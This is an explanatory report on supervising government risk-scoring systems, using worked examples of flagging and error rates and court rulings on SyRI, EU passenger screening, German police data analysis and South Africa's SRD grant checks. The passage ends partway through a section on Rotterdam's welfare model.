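# Supervising Government Risk-Scoring Systems Before and After Use

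## What is a government risk-scoring system, and what does supervising one mean?

A government risk-scoring system is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that turns data about a person or case into a risk score. The score is a number or category that indicates how likely the person or case is to have a feature the authority is looking for, such as an overpaid benefit or a future offence. Officials use it to decide whom to investigate, stop or refuse. Some systems are short lists of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Others use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many past cases instead of following rules that people wrote in advance.

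Many current examples come from benefit offices. In the United States, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that flags possible problems in food-aid cases, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. SNAP, the food-aid programme, serves roughly 36 million people, and a new federal law will make most states with payment error rates of 6% or more pay part of the cost of benefits. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested, and advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards. Florida set aside $4 million for such a system. The error rates in WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) run only to May 2026, and the vendor signed its contract in September, so they cannot measure the software's effect.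 The article nonetheless suggests that the effort has backfired, since the state's average error rate rose slightly, from 14.49% to 14.61%.

Other authorities score people too. The European Union's ETIAS, a travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, provides for applications to be compared automatically with risk indicators. In the United States, the First Step Act of 2018 requires federal prisons to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending. Some scores concern need more than wrongdoing. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes how Allegheny County in Pennsylvania rates people who seek housing services from 1 to 10. The rating combines three models, which predict a jail stay, a hospital stay for a behavioural health problem and repeated emergency-room visits. Uptake is uneven, and the OECD's *Unlocking the potential of trustworthy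 AI in social security* reports that social security institutions in France and Italy are still mostly running pilots and tests.

### One claim, from data to decision

Take an invented benefit office that wants to find overpaid claims. Its system reads four kinds of record about each claimant: the address, monthly income, bank details and the log of appointments. These are the inputs. From them it checks four assessment criteria, the features that count for or against a person (many authorities call them indicators), and each carries a weight in points:

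| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Address shared with another claimant | 3 |
| Income that changed in three or more months | 2 |
| New bank account | 2 |
| Missed appointment | 1 |

The cut-off, the score at or above which the system flags a claim, is 5.

Suppose a claimant rents a room in a house where another claimant lives, and her wages changed in four months of the past year. She scores 3 plus 2, which reaches the cut-off, so the system flags her claim. The flag only selects her claim for review. A case reviewer, the official who handles individual flagged cases, opens the file and asks for payslips and a tenancy agreement. The office then decides whether to recover money, adjust the benefit or change nothing. The decision logic consists of the weights, the way they combine, the cut-off and the consequence of reaching it.

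The four criteria in the table can occur in sixteen combinations. Seven of these reach 5 points, and six of those seven include the shared address. The system flags a claimant who doesn't share an address only if she meets all three other criteria. The missed appointment changes the result only when her income has changed and her account is new, but she doesn't share an address. Anyone who wanted to challenge the system would start with the shared address and ask the office why it gave lodgers and hostel residents 3 points.

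How good is the selection? Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims, of which 500 contain an overpayment, and the system flags 1,000.

| | Overpaid | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases in which something is wrong, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of all cases with something wrong that the system flags, here 200 of 500, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of cases with nothing wrong that the system flags, here 800 of 9,500, or 8.4%. An office that wants to reassure people can accurately say that the system flags only 8.4% of honest claimants, while a critic can use the same 800 people to say, just as accurately, that four out of five flags are wrong.

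Reviewers who drew 1,000 claims at random would expect to find about 50 overpayments, so the points table finds four times as many as random selection would. Overall accuracy is a much poorer guide. The system sorts 89% of claims correctly (8,900 of 10,000), but a system that flagged no claims would sort 95% correctly.

In a real office, reviewers open the flagged files, so they learn about the 200 and the 800 but not the bottom row of the table. The office will not know about the 300 missed overpayments until someone also checks a random sample of the claims that the system did not flag. Precision can be calculated from the daily reviews with almost no extra work, but recall and the false positive rate require that additional check.

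### Scores that select and scores that decide

The invented office uses its score to select claims for a check, as did SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to find possible benefit fraud. When a score decides a case instead, the program itself refuses the application or stops the payment, without an official judging the case first. Authorities rely on this difference when they defend their systems, sometimes with careful wording. In an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions denied that it uses machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reports that the department is testing a model that picks claims for review, which is a different step from referring them for fraud investigation.

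The difference is real but smaller than it looks. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argues in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automatic. His reason is that a person without the time, context or skill to judge a case may rubber-stamp what the computer proposes. Selection also burdens claimants even if every reviewer does the job perfectly, because the 800 with nothing wrong must still find their papers and wait for an outcome.

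### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

How much an outsider can check depends heavily on how the system produces its score. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government systems by what people can do with them, and treat a technical difference as important only if it changes, for instance, whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. Three of their five classes matter most for risk scores. (The other two cover general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and agents that act on their own.)

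Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote, such as the benefit office's points table. People can read these rules, but the rules can still cause harm. When the benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule or software that distorted the policy. A rule that counts more than six months of unemployment against an applicant may also unintentionally disadvantage women on maternity leave. And a system with thousands of intersecting rules can be as hard to understand as any statistical model.

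In a glass-box system, the computer learns the weights from past cases, but an expert can still read them. A model whose logic people can read directly is usually called an interpretable model, whether a person or a computer set the weights. The typology's example of a glass-box system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County has used since August 2016 to help its child-protection hotline staff decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate.

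The second version of that tool shows what "readable" means in practice. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe starting from 451 variables about the child, the family and the alleged perpetrator, drawn from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records. LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weight of less useful variables to zero, kept 126, including the number of recent reports about the child, a parent's months in the county jail and whether Medicaid paid for the birth. The county gives out the weights on request, so an expert with a spreadsheet can trace any score back to its parts, though 126 weights are far more than a parent or a hotline worker could hold in mind.

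The model predicts whether authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Allegheny County's public page about the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, refers instead to the likelihood of "harm". The two differ because a removal is something the child-protection system itself brings about. The developers saw this problem and compared the scores with hospital records. Children in high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital encounter for an injury, so the score does track something beyond the agency's own practices. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for other children (1.89).

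The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Each step covers five per cent of the child-referral records, so the score is a rank, and scores alone don't show how much the risk differs between children. *Better Together* (2025) tested a similar tool elsewhere in a field experiment, and there a score of 15 stood for a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 for 48%. In Allegheny, the highest score of any child counts for the whole referral. If it exceeds 17 and a child of 16 or under is involved, an investigation becomes the default, and a senior official who wants to skip it must justify this in writing. About 24% of referrals fall into this group. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that in the tool's early years, between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default in only 61% of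 these referrals.

Readable weights do not settle whether the system is fair, partly because important choices are made outside them. *The Devil is in the Details*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights organisation, examines one such choice, the rule that the highest score in a household counts. In its example, three siblings score 5, 10 and 18, and the family counts as high-risk even though the hotline call was about the child who scored 5. Under this rule, 33% of Black households were labelled high-risk, against 20% of other households. Allegheny County later commissioned an evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), which found that racial differences in outcomes shrank after the tool and related policy changes were introduced. The two findings are compatible because the ACLU counted labels, while the evaluation measured what happened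 to children once staff had acted. The tool's own effect on those outcomes is hard to separate from that of the other policy changes.

Even an expert cannot usefully follow the logic that a black-box system has learned. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Checkers can only run test cases through the system or rely on a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a result after the model has produced it. Agencies accept this mainly because they hope for better predictions.

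In Allegheny, a random forest predicted little better than a readable model. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the models by the probability that a case with the predicted outcome gets a higher score than a case without it, which would be 50% if scores were random. The readable model reached 76.0% and the random forest 76.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. At the high-risk cut-off, both had a precision of 47.6%. The random forest caught slightly more of the later removals (56.6% against 53.7%), but it also flagged slightly more referrals. These results come from one county and one kind of data, and photographs or free text might well give a different result.

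A system in any of these classes may also be self-learning, meaning it can change its own criteria or weights without a human approving the change. Most models that learn from data do not do this after they are put into use. The Allegheny developers, for example, trained their model on old records, and its weights stay the same until people install a new version.

### What supervision adds

In this report, supervision means checks on the system by a supervisor, which is a body or court outside the unit that runs it. The case reviewer who opens flagged files is therefore not a supervisor, nor is their line manager. Ex-ante supervision covers checks made before a system, or a material change to it, goes into use. Ex-post supervision covers checks made during or after use, both of single cases and of the system as a whole.

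Allegheny had something resembling both. An ethical review preceded the launch, and outside evaluators reported on the tool's introduction and effects in 2018 and 2019. However, the department that runs the tool had hired them and could choose whether to act on their findings. The tool's history also shows why initial approval cannot last. Within about two years, the county's benefit records had changed so much that they no longer matched the data used to build the first version, and the developers dropped the records from the second.

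Transparency, explanation, audit and oversight are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Publishing facts about a system, as the county did with its list of variables, makes them available to anyone. But a parent whose family the tool has flagged learns little from that list. She needs someone to explain the result, which means telling her truthfully, and in terms she can use, which facts raised the score. A system is explainable if someone can do this and can also explain how the system works in general to whoever has to check it.

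Verifying means testing a particular claim against evidence, and published documents are not enough to do that. For example, the method report on the Allegheny tool gives the chosen model's precision at the high-risk cut-off as about 43% in the text but 47.6% in a table. Readers can see the mismatch but need the data to resolve it.

Supervision draws on all of these and adds a standard to judge by and some way to ensure the judgment has consequences. Suppose a supervisor confirms the benefit office's claim of 20% precision. The office may still lack a lawful ground for counting a shared address against people, and a precision figure can't provide one. The ACLU had the county's weights and nearly the same data the developers had used, which is more than many official bodies ever obtain, so it could recalculate the scores and publish the results. It asked the county twice, in January and February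 2023, to comment on its findings, but had received no response by the time it published.

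## What have courts required of risk scoring by the state?

Unlike the ACLU in Allegheny County, the judges in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) had no weights or criteria to work with, because the Dutch state refused to disclose them. The European Union's highest court ruled on related problems in air passenger screening in 2022, and Germany's constitutional court did so for police databases in 2023. All three courts were judging laws, and none examined a model or measured how often its flags were right. Their rulings therefore show what a law has to guarantee, but little about how well these systems worked.

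### SyRI and the model the judges never saw

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked records from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate to find possible fraud. Dutch authorities had linked files in this way for years before parliament regulated SyRI. In the Waterproof project, begun in 2005, they used consumption figures from water companies to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. The SyRI legislation, in force from 2014, listed 17 categories of usable data, including housing, debts, pensions and earlier penalties. No other categories were allowed, but the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the list.

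A project began when two or more of these bodies asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for a particular purpose. A foundation that processes data for municipalities replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the linked files through the risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged and sent their data to an analysis unit at the labour inspectorate, where staff decided who was worth investigating. The minister issued a "risk report" for each of those people, which could stay in a register for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell them, but they could find out if they thought to ask to see the register.

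The civil-society groups that sued the State described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning whose logic people usually cannot read. The State replied that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree". The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had earlier likened SyRI to self-learning systems, but the cabinet had disagreed. The Hague District Court could not check the State's description because the State had withheld the model and its indicators, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The judges assumed in the State's favour that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but they also took into account that the legislation left room for it.

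The State did describe the outline of the model. Each indicator earned points, and a total below a fixed cut-off produced no flag, much as in the invented benefit office's table. The points depended partly on how unlikely an indicator was, with rarer ones earning more. Rarity alone is a strange basis for setting weights. One example in the legislative papers was a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles within a short time. Few people do that, but whether it deserves points depends on how many of them turn out to have committed fraud. The State said that the inspectorate had validated the model and that its indicators had worked in practice, but it gave the court no evidence for either claim.

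The judges found that this lack of insight made it hard for a person with a risk report to defend herself against it, and that someone whose data had passed through SyRI without a flag could not tell whether the authorities had used them properly. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court did not consider that unlawful in every case, but it saw a risk that a model drawing on so much data would discriminate by making links based on low income or an immigrant background. Nobody outside could assess whether the State had dealt with that risk. The inspectorate's staff did look for wrongly flagged people, but their selection method was also secret, and the only outside check was general monitoring by the data protection authority afterwards.

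There was also no independent review of a project as a whole before it started. Each participating body judged only whether its own files were necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The labour inspectorate had a seat in that group, could take part in a project and analysed the results. When the claimants pointed this out, the State did not explain how it kept those roles apart. It also argued that a privacy impact assessment of the law made separate ones for each project unnecessary. The judges were not persuaded, noting that as far as they knew there had been only five projects under the law.

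On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect because they breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life only as far as is necessary in a democratic society.

The court also rejected much of the claimants' case. It accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem, citing uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. It did not require the State to prove in advance that SyRI was effective. It did not regard risk profiles as unlawful in themselves, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had exchanged a limited set of data and could justify their profiles by objective criteria.

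The judges in the SyRI case objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other legal safeguards to make up for it, so a secret model might be lawful if those safeguards were strong enough. They did not list which safeguards would be enough, but review by an independent body before each project is a likely candidate, since they counted its absence against SyRI. Although the State lost largely because nobody could verify its system, the judges refused to order it to disclose the models from two projects. They reasoned that the claimants could seek disclosure in an administrative court and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not in itself create a duty to disclose.

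The court did not identify anyone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, but only the State held the evidence that could have shown how the system treated people, and it chose not to produce it. The court also left open whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under the EU's data protection regulation. The EU's highest court later answered that question for private credit scores in SCHUFA.

### What the EU court wants passengers, judges and authorities to see

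The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) ruled in *Ligue des droits humains* on a Belgian human-rights league's challenge to Belgium's law on passenger data. The law implemented a 2016 EU directive on passenger name records, the booking information that airlines hold. In each country, a passenger information unit automatically compares these records with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must check every match by hand before passing it to the police or another authority.

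The judges built on two earlier decisions. The first, Opinion 1/15 (2017), concerned a planned agreement with Canada on passenger data. Irion (2022), in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, considers it the court's first examination of such a system. The judges took from it standards for comparing passengers with databases, and the rule that a court or independent authority must normally give advance approval for any later search of a passenger's record. The second decision, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), concerned the mass retention of communications data. Following it, the judges allowed a country to screen all flights within the EU only during a genuine terrorist threat, for a limited time, and subject to review by a court or an independent body whose decisions are binding.

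The court upheld the directive, but only by reading it much more narrowly than its wording suggests. It held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Its second reason was that artificial intelligence is opaque, so it may be impossible to understand why a program matched a particular passenger. The human check of each match could then become pointless, and the passenger could lose her right to an effective remedy in court, especially if she wanted to argue that the result was discriminatory.

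Criteria written by people must also meet strict rules. Even a neutrally worded criterion is unacceptable if it puts people of a certain religion or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must cover exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. The benefit office's points table would fail that test because all four of its criteria count against the claimant. To meet it, the table could, for example, subtract points when the office already has a tenancy agreement that explains a shared address. The units must also review their criteria regularly and use what they have learned from wrong matches to reduce the number of such matches.

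The court was unusually specific about who must be able to examine what:

| Who | What they must be able to see or understand |
|---|---|
| The passenger, before going to court | How the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to sue. The authority may keep the criteria themselves secret at this stage |
| The passenger, in court | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs, except where there is a threat to State security |
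| The court | The same material, without that exception |
| The unit's data protection officer | All the data that the unit processes, including the criteria and databases |
| The national supervisory authority | The criteria and databases, which its investigations, inspections and audits may cover |

The judges did not show how to explain to a passenger how the criteria work without telling her what they are, which is difficult. She must also know that there is something to challenge. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the ruling as creating a new duty to notify people after a match and points out that the directive's text contains no such duty. He is not a neutral observer. He discloses that he worked for a German organisation on a similar case against the directive, and he thinks the court should have struck the directive down. But his point about the text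 is sound. Under the exception for State security, only the judge will see the criteria in some cases. The same court later considered whether a business secret can justify a similar restriction in Dun and Bradstreet Austria.

The court required states to give the supervisory authority, the data protection officer and the unit itself the staff and equipment they need for their checks, since a legal right of access is of little use to an authority without staff. The units must also document their processing, including manual checks, so that others can later verify whether it was lawful.

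Those checks are a heavy burden. Thönnes considers a large number of wrong matches mathematically almost certain, and he doubts that any review criteria could cope with them. Suppose a million passengers include 100 who deserve investigation, and a system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 10,089 people, of whom 9,999 have done nothing. Its false positive rate is low, but its precision, the share of flagged people who deserve investigation, is below 1%, and staff must find the 90 among the others. The court noted that automated processing has a "fairly substantial" margin of error, and it relied on the human check to catch the mistakes.

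### Does the ruling bar all machine learning?

Readers have disagreed about what the judgment prohibits since the day it was issued. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, announced in a press release, *Court ruling on passenger data*, that authorities may not use black-box machine-learning algorithms to assign risk values. Two days after the judgment, Thönnes read it more narrowly. He wrote that the court excluded systems that can change their criteria without any human intervention or review, and perhaps also systems too opaque for a person to challenge effectively. He thought this might cover most of the AI software then available. It would not cover a future system that could give satisfactory reasons for its results, and it might not cover training methods in which people intervene while the system learns. He feared that security agencies could get around the ban by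 choosing the right software.

The wording supports both a broad and a narrow reading of the exclusion. The judges put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same, and treated opacity as typical of artificial intelligence in general. But they also described the excluded technology as capable of changing the assessment "without human intervention or review", a qualification they would not have needed if they had meant to exclude every model that learned its weights from data.

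Neither of the court's objections would apply to a passenger system built like the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, with learned weights that are fixed and readable, though one could still ask whether the unit had "set" criteria that a computer selected. A points table that adjusted its own weights every night would fall under the ban, even if anyone could read it, because nobody would have approved the changes.

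A random forest that the unit trained once and then froze is the hard case, because it is opaque but cannot change itself. Breyer's reading would exclude it. On the narrower reading, which fits the text better, it is not automatically unlawful, but the unit would still have to check each match against objective criteria, enable the passenger to understand how the program works and let a judge examine how it operates. Those requirements will be hard to meet with an opaque model, so in practice the two readings may often lead to the same result.

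The ruling's reach beyond air travel is less certain. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) finds many standards in it for future security instruments and discusses them in relation to proposals against online child sexual abuse material. The word "pre-determined" comes from the passenger directive and may not appear in the law a benefit office applies. But the right to an effective remedy, on which the court's argument about opacity rests, comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and applies wherever a state is carrying out EU law.

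### Police data analysis in Germany

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) considered a different sort of tool. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the software company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It joins separate police databases so that officers can search them together and trace connections between people. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these, they were trying to prevent possible future offences rather than avert a danger that had already arisen. Hamburg had passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not used it.

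The Hessian police used hessenDATA more as a search tool than as a scoring system. The judgment is relevant to risk scores because both laws were worded loosely enough to let software rate how dangerous a person is. The state governments replied that the police did not use the laws this way and that some of what the laws allowed was not yet technically possible. The court held that this made no difference because a law must be constitutional in everything it permits. The judges in The Hague had reasoned similarly about the SyRI legislation, which left room for deep learning.

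The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the police need stronger grounds the more data they may use and the freer they are in their methods, because both make the interference with people's control over their own data more serious. Hesse and Hamburg had set almost no limits. The linked files could contain details of victims and witnesses, and a single radio cell query, which collects phone traffic data from a given area, produces around 100,000 pieces of data. Powers this broad require at least an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. The two laws allowed analysis in any "justified individual case" where it was necessary to prevent offences from a long list, which the court found far too weak a requirement.

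A legislature can still allow the police to act earlier if it restricts the tool. The statute itself must limit the data and the methods, and it must expressly exclude self-learning systems. The police or their ministry may settle the technical details, but they must lay down the criteria in general terms, document them and publish them. The court requires this because people whose data the police analyse usually never learn of it, so they do not sue, and judges do not get the steady flow of cases they would normally use to set limits on a vague power. Publication partly makes up for that, and it gives data protection officers a fixed rule against which to check what the police do.

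Hesse's practice showed why they need one. Officials told the court that they examined the circumstances of each case before using the tool. But it emerged at the hearing that the police had identified whole fields of crime in which they always expected further offences, which leaves little for an individual examination to decide. The ministry likewise treated all the data in the platform as suitable for every analysis. The court could not look further into how the police made their predictions, because Hesse had not documented its practice publicly.

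The judges also described what effective oversight involves. Officers must state in writing, in every case, why they are analysing certain data to prevent certain offences. Because there are so many cases, independent data protection officers can share the work with officers inside the police, and they can check a random selection. More complex software needs safeguards against its high error rates, and the court said the legislature may have to provide for state monitoring of how the software performs over time. The judges did not decide whether the safeguards in Hesse and Hamburg were adequate, because the complainants had not argued their objections to transparency and oversight in enough detail. The court's comments on random checks and monitoring are therefore guidance, though from a very authoritative source.

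The judges took a more graduated position on self-learning systems than the EU court did. They cited *Ligue des droits humains* on the difficulty of scrutinising such systems, but allowed the police to use them if special procedural safeguards make up for the reduced scrutiny. A legislature must expressly exclude these systems if it wants to allow analysis before any identifiable danger exists.

The court declared Hamburg's provision void because nobody was using it. Hesse could keep its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but the police could use it only if they had specific facts pointing to a particularly serious offence and expected similar offences that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They also had to explain in writing why the data were suitable, and they could not use information from phone surveillance, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive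 methods. Both states kept their powers to analyse data to avert an existing danger. Hesse's parliament rewrote its provision in the summer of 2023. The dispute has since spread to other states. In July 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil-rights organisation for which Thönnes had worked, brought a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's rules on police data analysis.

### Where the three courts part ways

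Much of the apparent conflict between the German and EU rulings on secrecy comes from the different levels of detail they address. The German judges want the authorities to publish general rules, such as which databases the police may include and what kinds of search they may run. The EU court lets a passenger information unit withhold the actual criteria that produce a match from a passenger until she sues. A benefit office could publish that it scores addresses, income changes and bank accounts, and disclose the points and the cut-off only to courts and supervisors. The Hague judges might well have accepted such an arrangement, since it would have given someone outside the system a way to verify it.

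All three courts also considered what happens after a system is in use. The EU court made regular review of the criteria compulsory, and the German court thought that monitoring of complex software might be necessary. Under the SyRI legislation, participating bodies already had to report the outcome of each risk report, and the minister had to use those outcomes to evaluate the model. The court still ruled against the legislation. The people who ran the model and used its results also evaluated it, and their evaluations did not show outsiders how it worked.

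Courts agree less about whether independent checks must come before use. The Hague judges objected that no independent body had reviewed each SyRI project before it began. The EU court requires prior approval when an authority wants to look up a passenger's record later, except in urgent cases, but not for the routine automated screening of everyone on a flight. The German court relied on limits in the statute, published rules and written reasons, and did not require an outside body to approve each analysis. The SyRI judgment is therefore the main support for arguing that the law already requires independent review before a scoring system is used. It came from a court of first instance, and the judges weighed the missing review together with other defects.

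## What must a supervisor be able to see?

A supervisor has to see a system's inputs, assessment criteria and decision logic, because any one of them can be wrong while the other two are in order. The supervisor also needs records of what happened in individual cases. The Dutch State withheld the SyRI model and its indicators from the judges in The Hague. If it had disclosed them, the judges could have checked how the points added up and debated the indicators, but they still would not have known whether the linked files were correct.

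| Layer | Records a supervisor needs |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The source of each item of data, the date of its last update, the error rate in a checked sample, and the method of matching records from different sources |
| Assessment criteria | The full list of indicators with exact definitions, the evidence for each, and the name of whoever approved it |
| Decision logic | The weights, the code or model file, the cut-off, the consequences of a flag, and a dated history of every version |
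| All three | Logs of individual cases, the outcomes of investigations, and case reviewers' overrides |

### Three faults in the benefit office

The invented benefit office takes its addresses from a municipal register. One claimant's lodger moved out last year, but the register still lists him, so the system gives her 3 points for a shared address. It adds 2 points for her new bank account and flags her with a score of 5, when her score should be 2. The points table doesn't show whether the register is right. To find the mistake, someone has to compare a sample of register entries with tenancy agreements or ask the claimants.

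A supervisor who doesn't know the weights can learn little from a register's error rate. Eight of the sixteen possible combinations of criteria do not include a shared address. In five of those eight, a false shared address turns an unflagged claim into a flagged one. A missed appointment recorded by mistake changes the result in only one combination. If both sets of records were equally unreliable, the office should correct the address records first.

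The criterion of changing income has a different problem. It can add points to the scores of people who are no more likely than claimants in general to have been overpaid. Suppose 1,000 claimants had incomes that changed in three or more months, and 80 of them (8%) were overpaid, compared with 5% of all claimants. Suppose also that 600 of the 1,000 are seasonal workers, of whom 30 were overpaid. Their rate is 5%, the same as for all claimants, but the system still gives them 2 points. The higher rate in the whole group comes from the other 400, of whom 50 were overpaid. To discover this, a supervisor would need the evidence behind the criterion, split by type of work. The system doesn't read type of work, so she would have to check a sample of files.

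Suppose a manager lowers the cut-off from 5 to 4 without telling anyone. The system now flags nine combinations instead of seven, adding people who share an address and have missed an appointment, and people with a changing income and a new account. This would look like a rise in suspicious claims in the office's monthly figures. A version history would show the date of the change, the old and new values, and who approved it.

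After that change, the system flags three hypothetical claimants on the same day. Anna is the woman whose lodger has left. Ben, a farm worker, scores 5 because he shares a house and his wages vary with the harvest. Carla scores 4 because she shares a flat and missed an appointment.

A supervisor who could check only the inputs would find Anna's outdated address but no errors for Ben and Carla, whose data are correct. With only the list of indicators and the evidence for them, she would question the points Ben received for his changing income, but she would have no reason to doubt Anna's address and no way of knowing about the cut-off. With only the code, the weights and the version history, she would notice the lower cut-off that caught Carla, but Anna and Ben would appear to have been scored as intended. She could probably see from the code that changing income counts, but not why the office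 chose it.

### Records of individual cases

A log must preserve the data as they were when the system calculated the score, together with the score, the date and the version. If the municipality has since corrected Anna's address, running her case again gives 2 points, and without the original data nobody can explain why the system flagged her. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a review of research on auditing AI, lists access to logs as a condition for outside scrutiny, along with documentation, traceable data and the attributes of the model.

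The record of an investigation should give the cause of any overpayment, which may be fraud, a claimant's honest mistake or the office's own error. An office that records all three as "hits" will overstate how much fraud its system finds. Records of overrides are most useful if they include the reviewers' reasons. If 300 of the 800 files that reviewers closed with nothing wrong had a note saying that the other occupant had moved out, a supervisor would suspect errors in the address register even before checking it.

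### South Africa's check on bank deposits

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant went wrong in all three layers, although very little of its logic was secret. Its automated check decides who is eligible, which is not strictly a risk score, but it needs the same kinds of record. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, and it now pays R370 a month to working-age adults whose income is no more than R624. The social security agency, SASSA, looks applicants up in government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks banks how much money has come into their accounts.

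On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled on a challenge by two civil-society groups, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge found, and the parties accepted, that the databases used to check applicants were out of date. They still listed people who were no longer active in them, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) rejected applicants without finding out why they were listed. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley thinks this probably made some people look employed when they were not.

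Accurate bank data could still mislead, because the check counted every deposit as income. Two staff members of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, which represented a friend of the court in the later appeal, gave an example in the Daily Maverick. An unemployed woman collects money from relatives for her aunt's funeral, and the system rejects her because of the deposits. Loans and contributions to a savings club can have the same effect. An auditor who saw only the code might have found no fault, since it correctly compared a total with R624.

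When the two checks disagreed, the bank result took precedence. Twala saw no good reason for this and noted that SASSA's own reports had called the bank check a blunt instrument.

An earlier change to the income limit shows why a supervisor needs more than one figure about a system's results. In April 2022 the government lowered the limit from R595 to R350 and allowed only online applications. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April, but applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. The approval rate was therefore about 69% in both months, and anyone watching only that rate would have missed the change. The limit was at least public, so the civil-society organisation Black Sash could challenge it that June, and the government agreed in a settlement to raise it to R624.

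The number of people the checks wrongly rejected is uncertain. The claimants cited an October 2021 report that suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, because the unemployment data were one to two years old. That estimate predates the regulations in dispute. In the court appeal, the groups put the databases' error rate at 33% and said that 99% of applicants' appeals failed, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). The rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence, so someone with money for a funeral in her account had no way to explain it. The 99% therefore may not mean that nearly all of those appeals were hopeless.

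The National Treasury argued that the bank check was the most reliable proof of income available, and that without it the state would pay the grant to almost everyone, including people who did not need it. Twala agreed that a programme of this size needs safeguards against abuse, but concluded that the government was using these safeguards to keep eligible people out and save money. He struck down both checks, defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, and allowed new evidence on appeal.

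In March 2025 he gave the government leave to appeal, as Damons (2025) reported in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to allAfrica's *South Africa*, the state's lawyer conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. He also warned of "administrative paralysis" if humans had to take over the work, with about 15 million people on the system. SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month. The judges reserved their decision, and there was no sign of a ruling by early October 2026.

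### Taking apart Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam's welfare model was much harder to understand than a limit of R624. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated those with the highest scores, 1,000 people on average. Some of them had to hand over bank statements, and others had investigators in their homes, reportedly counting toothbrushes. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and case workers' comments on people's physical appearance.

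The model was a gradient boosting machine, a collection of 500 decision trees. Training added the trees one at a time, each built to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is a woman, and produces a value. The program combines the 500 values into a score between 0 and 1.

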